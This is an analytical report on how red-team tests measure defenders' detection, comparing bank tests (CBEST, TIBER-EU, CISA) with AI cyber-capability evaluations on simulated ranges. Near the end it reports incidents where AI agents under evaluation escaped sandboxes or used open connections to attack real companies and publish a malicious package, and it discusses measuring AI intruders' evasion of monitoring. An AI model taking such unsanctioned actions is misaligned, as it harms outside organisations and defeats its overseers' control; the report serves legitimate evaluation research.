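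Even with perfect clocks, an alert that follows an attack step may have another cause. Suppose a server produces six unrelated alerts a day at random times, and the defenders claim any alert on it within an hour after a step. The chance of an accidental match is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent, for each step. If the 12 steps that raised no alert in the fictional test had all taken place on servers like this one, the defenders would, on average, claim two or three detections they had not made. A match is much more convincing if the alert also names the account or file that the testers used.

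The testers can influence the result by how they divide the attack into steps. Neither the Commission's list of contents nor the ECB's guidance on the two reports defines an attack step. If the fictional testers described the five unlogged steps inside the network as one step, "explore the network", the total number of steps would fall from 18 to 14. The share that the defenders acted on would rise from 17 to 21 per cent, and the share missing from the logs would fall from 39 to 21 per cent, even though the attack was the same. Using the standard technique names from MITRE ATT&CK makes the division less arbitrary, but the testers would still have to decide whether using one technique on ten machines is one step or ten.

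One alert can also lead to several discoveries. An analyst who investigates the twelfth step may find traces of the four before it. This is good detective work, but by then the intruder has already completed those steps. If the record has only a yes or no for each step, it will look as if the analyst noticed all five as they happened. Recording the time of each discovery avoids this.

Finally, the required reports do not count false alarms. The blue team's report starts from the attack steps, so it leaves out alerts unrelated to the testers. A bank could get an alert for all 18 steps by setting its software to raise one at almost every event, even though this would make its analysts' work impossible.

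The number of other alerts also affects how a reader should judge the analysts. If the fictional bank had 3,000 alerts during the 12 weeks, its analysts handled about 36 a day, and the testers caused only one in 500. Mishandling three of the testers' six alerts would then be easier to understand than if there had been 60 alerts in all, or less than one a day. With 3,000 alerts, the bank may need better detection rules or more analysts, but with 60 it should find out why its staff closed three genuine warnings.

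## What the published results show about detection

A bank's step-by-step record of a test stays with the bank, the companies it hired and the authorities, and the public gets only summaries. British regulators publish a report each year on the latest round of CBEST tests, but they do not name the firms or give a figure for how often the defenders noticed the testers. For accounts of detection in individual tests, readers have to turn to the US agency CISA, which has described several of its own tests in detail but does not identify any of the tested organisations as a bank.

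### Three years of CBEST reports

As of early December 2026, the latest annual CBEST report was the 2025 edition, which covers 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures, such as clearing houses. The regulators published it on 20 January 2026, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026).

The Bank of England describes firms whose monitoring was so poorly tuned that they struggled to spot the attack in its early stages. Some had trouble with endpoint detection, the software that watches individual laptops and servers. Some failed to notice data leaving the firm. Others did not inspect their network traffic well enough to tell the testers' activity from ordinary business. The Bank does not say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, so missed data theft could have been a problem at two of them or at twelve.

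The two earlier editions are even vaguer about numbers because neither gives the number of tests. The table compares the Bank of England's findings for 2023 and 2024 with the latest findings.

| Edition | Tests | Weaknesses listed under detection and response | Good practice in the same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not stated | Missing logs, or logs kept too briefly; too few specialists for complex responses; incident tickets that too many people could open | Some firms removed active attacks before these could affect important services |
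| 2024 | Not stated | Poorly tuned endpoint detection; missed data theft; failure to contain testers after detecting them; lack of communication channels during incidents | None listed |
| 2025 | 13 | Poorly tuned endpoint detection; missed data theft; poor inspection of network traffic | None listed |

The regulators test different firms each year and have changed how they arrange the findings, so the table is not evidence that firms fixed their logging after 2023 or learned to contain intruders after 2024. The 2024 edition, for example, lists poor traffic inspection under network security rather than detection, so a reader who compared only the parts on detection would take it for a new problem in 2025. The Bank explains in a footnote that its examples come from individual findings, so the good practice reported in 2023 may also have been rare.

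At some firms in the 2024 round, the defenders noticed the intruders but could not contain them. Those firms would be successes in a simple count of detections. The 2023 and 2024 editions also both describe a way for intruders to follow the response to their own attack, either through open incident tickets or because the responders had no secure channel for talking to each other. Intruders who can see that an analyst has noticed them have time to react, which makes the detection less useful.

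Firms' assessments of their own threat intelligence show how hard it is to interpret changes from year to year. In 2023 and 2024, firms scored relatively low on the daily work of collecting and analysing intelligence. In 2025, most firms rated it as their strongest area, and average scores were above the target in every area. Firms may have improved, the regulators may have picked better firms that year, or firms may have rated themselves more generously.

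### What 469 successes leave out

The 2025 edition gives one figure that resembles a test result, a total of 469 "successful tactics", or an average of 36 per test. The regulators got it by matching the testers' methods to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which they did for the first time in that edition. The catalogue lists fewer than 20 tactics, each a broad aim such as getting in or moving between machines. The total must therefore include many repeats of the same tactic, unless the regulators were counting individual techniques.

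The regulators do not say how many attempts the testers made, so the results do not show whether the defences stopped most attempts or almost none. The success rate would be about 94 per cent if the testers made 500 attempts, but 23 per cent if they made 2,000.

Even a success rate would not show how often the testers were detected. In the fictional bank's test, the testers' last two steps each got customer data out of the bank and raised an alert. A count of successes would include those two steps along with the seven that left no trace in any log. The 13 firms behind the 469 could therefore have seen most of the attack and reacted too slowly, or seen nothing.

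The Bank also does not report when defenders first noticed the testers or in how many tests the testers received help (de-chaining). Some of the 469 successes may have come after such help. Others may have come from scenarios with a malicious insider, who starts with access that an outsider would have to gain. Insider scenarios were among the most common in 2025, along with attacks through suppliers and attempts to trick employees.

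*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest supervisory review found cyber and ICT weaknesses at 92 per cent of euro area lenders, and that nearly three quarters received poor scores. The much-quoted 92 per cent reflects supervisors' judgement of how banks manage their technology and doesn't measure how often they detect intruders. A bank could be included because of its outdated software and still have excellent analysts. The national authorities that run TIBER-EU tests would have to count attack steps and leg-ups in the same way to produce a European detection rate.

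### CISA's tests, one by one

Some of CISA's reports list the testers' actions and the defenders' reaction to each, which CBEST's reports do not. These lists come from the phase of a test in which the testers try to get caught.

In the 2022 test of a large organisation, the testers first hid and then tried to provoke a response, over three months in total. CISA says nobody noticed them while they were hiding. Its evidence is mainly that the organisation never asked them whether some suspicious activity was theirs. This is weaker evidence than a search of the defenders' own records would give, because an analyst can glance at an alert and close it without contacting anybody.

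The testers then carried out 13 deliberately conspicuous actions. They sent a gigabyte of fake sensitive data out of the network, locked several administrators out of their accounts and ran simulated ransomware on employees' computers. For each action, CISA listed which tools should have picked it up and what it expected the defenders to do. The organisation reported no reaction to 10 of the 13. It did react to the other three:

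- The defenders interrupted a mass query of the network's directory of users and machines, isolated the computer it came from and sent it for forensic examination.
- Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file.
- Four employees reported the simulated ransomware.

CISA nevertheless writes in its summary that the organisation did not detect the testers at any point, even when they tried to provoke a response. In its detailed findings, it writes more carefully that most of the provocations failed. The list supports the more careful statement, since the organisation reacted to three of the 13 provocations. Isolating a computer and sending it to forensic specialists is a clear response, even if the defenders never worked out the extent of the intrusion. Somebody who read only the summary would wrongly record that the organisation reacted to none.

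CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes another organisation that faced nearly the same 13 provocations. The results are harder to count. An automatic control removed two new accounts from the administrators' group, but no person seems to have noticed the accounts. A proxy, a server that passes traffic to the internet, probably blocked the first attempt to send out data. The second attempt succeeded, and the defenders cut off the computer hours later. After a network scan, the defenders found and blocked a different tool but did not report the scan.

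The table sorts both sets of reactions into categories, which are an interpretation of CISA's descriptions. One entry in the later list counts as two events because it covers two kinds of movement between machines.

| Reaction to the 13 provocations | 2022 test | Test published in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People responded or reported the event | 2 | 4 |
| People responded, but perhaps to something else | 0 | 1 |
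| Only an automatic control responded | 1 | 4 |
| No reaction, or the relevant alert was switched off | 10 | 4 |

The second organisation reacted to 9 of 13 provocations (69 per cent) by the broadest count, and to 4 (31 per cent) if only clear responses by people count. The corresponding rates for the first organisation are 23 and 15 per cent. Anyone who publishes a detection rate has to choose which reactions to count, and here that choice can more than double the rate.

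The second organisation did better by either measure, but its defenders had been on alert for weeks. The testers had found a backdoor that an earlier security assessment had left on a web server. CISA thought this so dangerous that it officially warned the organisation during the test. The defenders began to hunt for intruders and declared an incident a week later. Over the following weeks, they cut the testers off from all but four of the machines where the testers had kept a foothold. Eventually the testers and the few insiders who knew of the test had the defenders report what they saw without blocking it. This resembles the catch-and-release arrangement in TIBER-EU.

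The defenders at the first organisation had no such warning before the provocations began. CISA's two lists therefore come from an unsuspecting team and one that already knew about an intruder, so the gap between 3 and 9 reactions is weak evidence that the second team was more skilled. The second team still deserves some credit for its hunt, because the warning concerned one server and the defenders found other traces of the testers on their own, partly by noticing that somebody had used a powerful login key at unusual times.

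CISA also admits that its testers could not see all of the second organisation's responses and had no white team to help assess them. The defenders may therefore have reacted in some cases where CISA reports that it identified no reaction. A TIBER-EU replay, which brings both sides and their logs together, should catch most such cases.

Defenders had many more chances to notice the intruders in a test that CISA reported in July 2024. Its testers spent about five months inside a US federal agency without being detected. The agency's defenders had no notice of the test. A fault in one of the testers' tools produced eight gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. After reaching their first objectives, the testers tried to attract attention by using a wider and often cruder range of methods. The defenders still detected nothing, so the result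 is hard to attribute to unusually stealthy testers.

### Two organisations, similar attacks

CISA came closest to a fair comparison in the two simultaneous tests it described in August 2026. The testers used nearly identical methods against a water utility and a government body, according to *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security warnings.

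At the water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links, and each click led to an alert of medium severity. According to eWeek, the utility's analysts isolated the three computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, the testers took over four computers. The software raised alerts there too, but the defenders did not respond effectively. CISA blamed this partly on the number of irrelevant alerts and partly on poor cooperation between the security analysts and the people in charge of the systems.

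Paganini writes that the government body never detected the breach and learned of it only when CISA told it afterwards. This is consistent with the alerts, because software can detect an intruder without anyone in the organisation noticing. In a table with a single "detected" column, either yes or no would be a true entry for this breach.

The testers eventually took full control of the domain at both organisations. At the utility, they did so only in the assumed-breach part of the test, which began when the utility's own IT staff ran the testers' program on a chosen internal machine. That takeover therefore does not show whether they could have got past the utility's analysts unaided.

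Of the five organisations in these reports, only the water utility promptly stopped the testers' first access. Two noticed nothing while the testers were hiding, one reacted after an official warning, and one did not act effectively on the alerts it had. These results don't show that one organisation in five can stop such an intruder, because the five may not be typical. At least four had asked CISA to test them, including both in the latest pair, as Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) notes. Volunteers may take security more seriously than others, or they may have asked because they were worried. CISA also decides which tests to write up, and it may prefer the instructive ones.

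CISA's experience goes beyond these five cases. In its November 2024 report, CISA says that its testers often get into an organisation's central directory, and that defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively are rare. This suggests that the published failures are not unusual, although CISA does not say how rare such defenders are.

### What a snapshot is good for

The authorities respond to the complaint that their tests are mere snapshots by saying that the tests exist to help firms learn. This is a good answer for the tested firm. If it fails to notice a gigabyte of data leaving its network even once, it learns that this can happen, and it doesn't need a statistic to learn that.

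In one example from the November 2024 test, the testers created a new account with the highest level of access, and nobody noticed. The organisation had an alert for this, but it was switched off. The insiders who knew of the test had the alert turned back on, the testers repeated the action, and this time the alert appeared. The organisation was able to find the fault, repair it and check the repair without knowing how common such faults are.

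But the British regulators also make broader claims. In the 2025 edition, the Bank of England writes that CBEST continues to "deliver strong assurance" about the sector's resilience. In the 2023 edition, the Bank says that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. Such a comparison would normally include the number of firms in each group and how many of them disrupted the attack. Without those numbers, readers can't check the claim, though it may well be true.

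Even if the regulators published the detection results, they would cover few tests. Suppose that defenders had caught the testers before they reached their main target in 6 of the 13 tests in the 2025 edition. If the 13 firms were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share among all similar firms would run from 19 to 75 per cent. The sample is not random, because the regulators pick firms whose failure would hurt the financial system, so the result would be weak evidence about a small insurer.

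The firms also face different attackers, from state-backed groups to disgruntled employees, and different testers. Like the ECB, the British regulators want firms to change their testing company between tests, and in the 2025 edition they say they will question firms that don't. This makes even one firm's results hard to compare over time.

CISA's provocations offer a partial way to compare detection between organisations. Its testers adapted their hidden attack to each organisation but ended with almost the same list of conspicuous actions. Two banks tested in that way could compare their reactions to the same events, provided that both sets of defenders knew equally little about the test. The comparison would show how well they notice an obvious intruder, but a bank that detects every provocation may still miss a stealthy one.

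### The case for secrecy and the case for figures

The authorities have sound reasons to keep individual reports secret. A full report describes how to attack a particular bank, and some of the weaknesses take months to repair. Removing the name may not be enough to hide which firm was tested. There were only 13 tests, spread over banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures, so a breakdown by type of firm could leave one or two firms in a group, and people in the industry might guess which they were.

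Publicity could also distort the tests, because a firm that expected its detection score to be made public would have more reason to warn its defenders or leave weak systems out of the scope.

The press reaction to CISA's latest report shows how quickly such scores would be treated as verdicts. CISA had tested one water utility and one government body, but the trade publication CyberScoop headlined its account *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), as if the results applied to both whole sectors. Financial authorities have avoided a pass mark for years, and they would probably lose control over whether results are read as a pass or a fail as soon as they published a ranking.

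None of this is a strong argument against publishing totals for all firms together. Criminals can already read in the annual reports that some large British financial firms fail to notice stolen data leaving their networks. Learning that the firms missed it in, say, 40 per cent of attempts would help them little. A bank's board would find the figure very useful, because it could compare it with the bank's own result and decide whether to spend more on detection.

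The regulators have also become more open over time without any obvious harm. *Cyber resilience good practice for firms*, a notice from the Financial Conduct Authority, announced one of the annual reports as the first that the regulators had published in full, apparently the 2023 edition, which matches the notice's wording. Two years later the regulators added the number of tests and observations about attack methods. CISA goes much further and describes attacks machine by machine, in cooperation with the tested organisations and without naming them. But most of those organisations had asked to be tested. A British bank selected by its supervisor is less able to refuse publication, so CISA's practice is a poor argument for publishing individual CBEST reports, even anonymous ones.

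A reasonable compromise would be to combine several years of tests and publish how many attack steps had each of the four detection outcomes, counting the steps before and after any help separately. No individual firm's score would appear, which would remove most of the temptation to cheat. Readers would learn whether firms mainly lack records or mainly ignore warnings, which the current reports don't show.

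Pooling would also make the figures somewhat more precise. If three years of 13 tests each produced 18 successful defences in 39 tests, the plausible range in the earlier example would narrow from 19–75 per cent to roughly 30–63 per cent. That range is still wide, and it still depends on the sample being random. Testing companies would first have to agree on what counts as one step, and the regulators would have to publish the range with the figure.

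## How AI cyber assessments treat defenders and detection

The Bank of England publishes how many of the testers' tactics succeeded, but not how often anyone noticed them. Evaluators of AI intruders also mostly report success but not detection, often because their simulated networks have no defenders.

In these assessments the intruder is an AI agent, a model that can run commands, look at the results and decide what to do next. It usually works in a simulated network called a cyber range. Evaluators can reset the range and repeat the same attack ten times, which no bank would allow on its live systems.

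### Two British ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models before and after release. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring it to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published in April 2026, describes the first model to complete all the steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

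A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten runs are too few to show that it was twice as likely to finish. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the completion rate is 7 to 65 per cent for the first version and 26 to 88 per cent for the second.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts elsewhere. The AI Security Institute therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already reach, and does not claim that the model could attack a well-defended one.

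Even a mediocre blue team could change the result, because a long attack gives it many chances to notice the intruder. If it had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, an intruder would complete all 32 steps unnoticed about 19 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). With a 10 per cent chance per step, the figure would be about 3 per cent. This calculation is simplified, since real steps are not independent and some are much noisier than others.

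*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports results from a harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

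Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team to watch the network or respond. The 12 successes are therefore no evidence that the model can avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an intruder had fewer ways in but less to search. Without users' ordinary activity in the logs, the model might also look easier to spot than it would be in a working company.

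Logs from The Last Ones would also be hard to interpret because an agent that isn't penalized for conspicuous activity has no reason to avoid it, whereas hired testers know they have to stay hidden. If evaluators found the model conspicuous in such logs, they would learn how it behaves when detection has no consequences, but not how well it could hide if asked to.

### What system cards measure

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports four tests of cyber capability, all of which involve finding flaws in software or turning them into working attacks. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The engine's built-in protections are on, but these are passive defences. The model has no network to cross, so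 the test does not measure whether anyone would notice the attack.

Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape its test environment, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

Outside companies sometimes add network tests. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, mentions a private range that no earlier model had solved end to end. Its builders had given it weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. These flaws are realistic, but a real company that has them may also have staff monitoring its alerts.

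OpenAI sorts its models by danger, and its definition of the top cyber level, "Critical", also leaves out detection. A model can reach that level without any evidence about whether defenders would catch it. It qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A hardened system is difficult to break into, but it may have nobody watching it. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the AI Security Institute considers that its results from Zero Energy support the rating.

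The security company Irregular scores evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a suite of 22 short challenges covering network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and also ran both models on longer attack scenarios.

| Average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack (short challenges) | 94% | 100% |
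| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (short challenges) | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (short challenges) | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at long attacks but no better at evasion. This suggests that evaluators cannot infer how stealthy a model is from how well it attacks.

The evidence is thin, however. Irregular does not explain what counted as evasion, which could range from getting a file past antivirus software to staying hidden from an analyst for a week. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two areas, both unsolved challenges must concern evasion, and a few difficult tasks may be lowering the evasion score.

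### Ranges with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders strengthened the machines' security, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. The attacker received an entry point and a set of objectives but no script.

Without defenders, it did well on most networks. It captured all five flags in one commercial training lab in 77 minutes and 52 per cent of the 27 flags in a larger 15-machine lab. On MHBench, an open-source platform, it captured 67 of 164 flags across eight scenarios. It also took full control of the domain in professional and military exercises with 20 or more machines.

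The defenders greatly reduced the attacker's success. On two MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker's share of captured flags fell from 100 per cent to zero under the best defensive arrangement. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. In a company scenario, it advanced a third as fast and took 45 per cent fewer machines, apparently 6 instead of 11.

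These figures, including the fall from 16 machines to none, measure how much the attacker lost, not how often defenders detected it. The defenders fixed weaknesses as well as looking for intruders, so some attacks may have failed against a repaired machine without any defender noticing. In the military scenario, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit part of one defender's success to protections the network already had.

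By contrast, in another of their results, a smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker in the company scenario ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. It also removed malware that Opus had left in place, but it did not replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. On the four-outcome scale used for banks, at least some of the attacker's steps would count as acted on, even though the defence failed.

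The AI defenders also differ from a bank's blue team, which has to notice an attack during its ordinary work. The researchers deploy the AI defenders only for the length of the exercise, which is 60 minutes on MHBench, so they are set up to expect an attack. In one arrangement, a single defender has full control of every machine and can change them all at once. Few organisations would give an AI system that much power. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

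Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the professional and military exercises, so they have an interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders. Still, their basic design, which tests the same network with and without a defender, is the clearest way to find out what the defender contributes.

Such experiments seem to be uncommon. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on testing defences by replaying attacks, finds that most AI defenders work in abstract simulators or follow fixed instructions. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) examines AI agents as a cheap way to run simulated attacks. The agents left traces of the kind that standard monitoring tools look for, but the researchers leave the question of which traces would raise an alert to future work. Whether an alert is raised separates "logged without an alert" from the next outcome on the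 scale.

### The conditions side by side

The table shows how far a warning could have travelled in each assessment. The last column is an interpretation based on the four detection outcomes. It describes what the set-up allowed, not what happened in any run.

| Assessment | Target and runs | Defences | What noise could cost the agent | Outcomes the set-up allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step company network; 10 runs for Mythos Preview | No defensive tools, no defenders | Nothing | Not logged, or logged without an alert |
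| Zero Energy | Hardened company network; 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra | Automated controls, no team | A block by an automated control | At most an alert that nobody reads |
| ExploitBench (Mythos 5.1 card) | 41 software flaws; 410 runs | Protections inside the software | Nothing | None, since there is no network to monitor |
| Irregular's evasion challenges | Part of a suite of 22 short challenges | Not described | Presumably, failing the challenge | Not described |
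| Dynamic ranges, undefended runs | From 6 machines to more than 20 | Whatever the network already had | Nothing from a defender | At most an alert that nobody reads |
| Dynamic ranges, defended runs | The same networks | AI agents that strengthen, watch and respond | Lost access or a blocked route | All four |

Only the defended runs could produce the last two outcomes, because an alert can be mishandled or acted on only if a human or AI is there to receive it.

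The Last Ones nearly has half of a reconciled timeline because it already divides the attack into steps. Mythos Preview completed a total of about 220 steps over ten runs. With monitoring on the range, the evaluators could have recorded a detection outcome for each one. They would then have had more observations of a single intruder than a bank gets from a whole red team test.

### Hints and starting access

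Financial testers log every leg-up. Evaluators of AI agents also help them, and they differ in how they count the help.

Anthropic reports the effect of encouragement separately in part of its ExploitBench results. In half the runs, the model made one uninterrupted attempt. In the other half, if it stopped early without a complete exploit, the software running the test told it to keep trying. The average score was 11.80 out of 16 without encouragement and 12.61 with it, an increase of about 7 per cent. But Anthropic's count of complete exploits, 222 in 410 runs, combines both halves, so it does not show how many the model produced without encouragement.

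The information a model is given can affect its results more than encouragement does. In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes to start from, and it built a working exploit in 245 of 250 runs, or 98 per cent. In another test, the model had to find flaws in open-source software on its own, with a place to start testing but no clues about the target. It earned the top score on 17 of roughly 830 starting points, or about 2 per cent. The supplied crashes do not explain the whole gap, because the tests use different software and the Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's protections. Quoting the 98 per cent without mentioning the crashes would still badly mislead a reader.

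In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, according to Thesis9. They still had no login credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold, as CISA's testers do in an assumed breach. Because the models had this help from the start, nobody can divide the runs into steps before and after it, as a bank can with a leg-up. In the next version, the institute plans to test a start outside the network separately from a start with a foothold inside.

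Agents may also find outside help on their own. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found attackers retrieving write-ups, which are published solutions to the exercises. An evaluator who did not check for this would credit the model with skill it had not shown. A test manager would call it an unapproved leg-up.

### Why evaluators leave defenders out

Until recently, AI models were not good enough for tests to need defenders. In the *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the best models solved half of the cyber range challenges and an older one solved 30 per cent, so a range without defenders could still separate strong models from weak ones. A good blue team might have pushed every score close to zero, and the evaluators would have learned less.

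This reason is disappearing. The AI Security Institute wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. It planned to use ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time response. Zero Energy included stronger controls but still had no responders.

Cost is another likely reason. Based on median times, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy took about 650 hours in total. Paying one analyst $50 an hour to cover a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would cost $770, more than four times the $168 spent on the model, and a realistic blue team has more than one member.

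Human defenders also remember earlier runs, so after three they would know where the attacker usually goes, and the fourth would no longer be a comparable test. The institute could hire new analysts for each run, but differences in their skill would add to the variation between runs. AI defenders avoid most of these problems because the evaluator can reset them along with the network.

Evaluators also want to know the most a model can do. Both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse, and Anthropic says the ability of the model without safeguards matters most for its assessment of risk. Leaving out defenders fits the same aim, because a model that fails in a defended range may have been a poor attacker or may have met an excellent defender, and evaluators who want to measure the attacker would have to work out which.

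An assessment without defenders measures the upper limit of a model's ability to break in. It doesn't measure stealth, which a real intruder may also need, because a model can only show stealth when someone is trying to detect it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue for AI defenders on the grounds that they improve along with the attackers and so keep the test difficult. But a test that gets harder each year can hide the attackers' progress. If attacker and defender both became twice as good, the score might not change, even though a water utility with the same analysts as before would be in more danger. Evaluators would need to keep testing against an old defender as a fixed standard, alongside the newest one.

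### What a result without defenders supports

Thesis9 reports that the AI Security Institute calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the model's ability, since more time or better instructions might reveal more of it. But the success rate on the undefended range is a ceiling on the rate against a defended one, because adding a competent blue team to the same range could hardly help the attacker.

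Defenders can learn very little from GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy, because the model might succeed against a watched version nearly every time or almost never. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative, because a model that cannot get through an unwatched network in a given time would presumably not get through a watched one in the same time. However, the institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

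The 12 runs also took place on one network. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate there starts at 74 per cent, but the runs do not show how the model would do on other networks. The financial tests have the opposite limitation, since they cover many firms but nobody repeats the same attack on any of them.

A fast intruder may not need to be stealthy. At the federal agency that missed CISA's testers for months, an attacker who needed only 15 hours would have finished within the first day, however noisy the attack was. Analysts at the water utility CISA tested isolated computers within minutes of an alert, so they would have had plenty of time to interrupt the same attack. Results from an unwatched range are therefore most worrying for organisations whose own networks are unwatched, provided those networks are about as hard to attack as the range.

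### Financial authorities and AI intruders

AI cyber assessments have developed largely separately from TIBER-EU and CBEST. Neither the AI Security Institute's account of Mythos Preview nor Irregular's account of GPT-6 Astra mentions either framework, so the comparison is an interpretation that neither source makes. The institute does draw on government experience of defending real networks, since the National Cyber Security Centre advised on the design of Zero Energy.

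Martin says the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, is among those worried about how advanced AI will affect cyber attacks and defence. This concern is about criminals and hostile states using AI, and it does not settle whether a bank may use an AI agent as a tester.

The existing European rules for testers would fit AI models awkwardly, because they require years of experience and references that a new model lacks. A model's score on a cyber range could replace only the evidence of skill. Evidence of care is harder to supply after a year in which several AI agents acted against real people and systems during tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after one such incident, the institute tightened internet access and began to monitor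 its evaluations in real time. The monitors watch the agent for safety, as a control team watches hired testers, and they know which agent they are looking for.

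## Adapting the procedure to an AI intruder

A bank's red team test sets a minimum standard for the attackers and measures the defenders. A test of an AI intruder measures the attacker, so the evaluator has to keep the defenders the same from one run to the next. Otherwise, when an agent goes unnoticed, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was stealthy or the analyst on duty was tired.

The combined procedure proposed here is an inference from the practices of the financial authorities and the AI developers, though Anthropic already recommends some of its steps.

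### What changes when the intruder is the subject

An assessment of an AI agent needs to state carefully how many defenders there were, what software they used, which logs they could see and what they could shut down. The European Central Bank suggests that a blue team's test report describe its levels of analysts, outside suppliers and sources of information. These details are useful background in a bank's test, but readers need them to make sense of an agent's score.

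The evaluator could measure the human defenders' skill beforehand with a scripted attack, a fixed list of steps much like CISA's 13 provocations. Describing the team is not enough, because two teams of the same size with the same software can differ greatly in skill. If one team acts on 12 of 20 steps and another on 4, an agent that goes undetected by the second team has achieved less.

Experienced human testers could also attack the same network under the same rules. A bank's board would learn little from hearing that an agent had reached the flag without a response in 3 runs of 10 unless it also knew that professional testers had done so in 2 of 10.

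The four detection outcomes also change meaning. An unlogged step is a fault that a bank should fix, but on a simulated network it mostly reflects how the evaluator set up the logs, so the agent should get no credit for it. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the analyst has failed, but so has an agent that was trying to avoid notice, because it triggered the alert. The evaluator should therefore report alerts as well as responses. Alerts are the better measure of how conspicuous the agent was, and responses show the consequences for the agent.

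With an AI intruder, the temptation to influence the result also moves from the defender's side to the attacker's. A bank wants its defenders to look good, whereas an AI developer may want a low score to make its model look safe to release, or a high one to advertise what the model can do.

### Agents that entered real systems

Financial red team tests run on live systems because they are meant to test a working bank. An evaluator of AI agents doesn't need one, and several incidents in 2026 showed what can happen when an agent reaches real systems.

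In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, comprising seven runs, in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

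*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also after a name clash. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The evaluation company Irregular was involved in the tests at all three developers.

Configuration errors let agents reach the internet at Meta and Anthropic, while in OpenAI's case an agent exploited an unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access deliberately. They took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs, according to the trade publication Cyber Daily. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that these attempts failed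 and caused no known harm.

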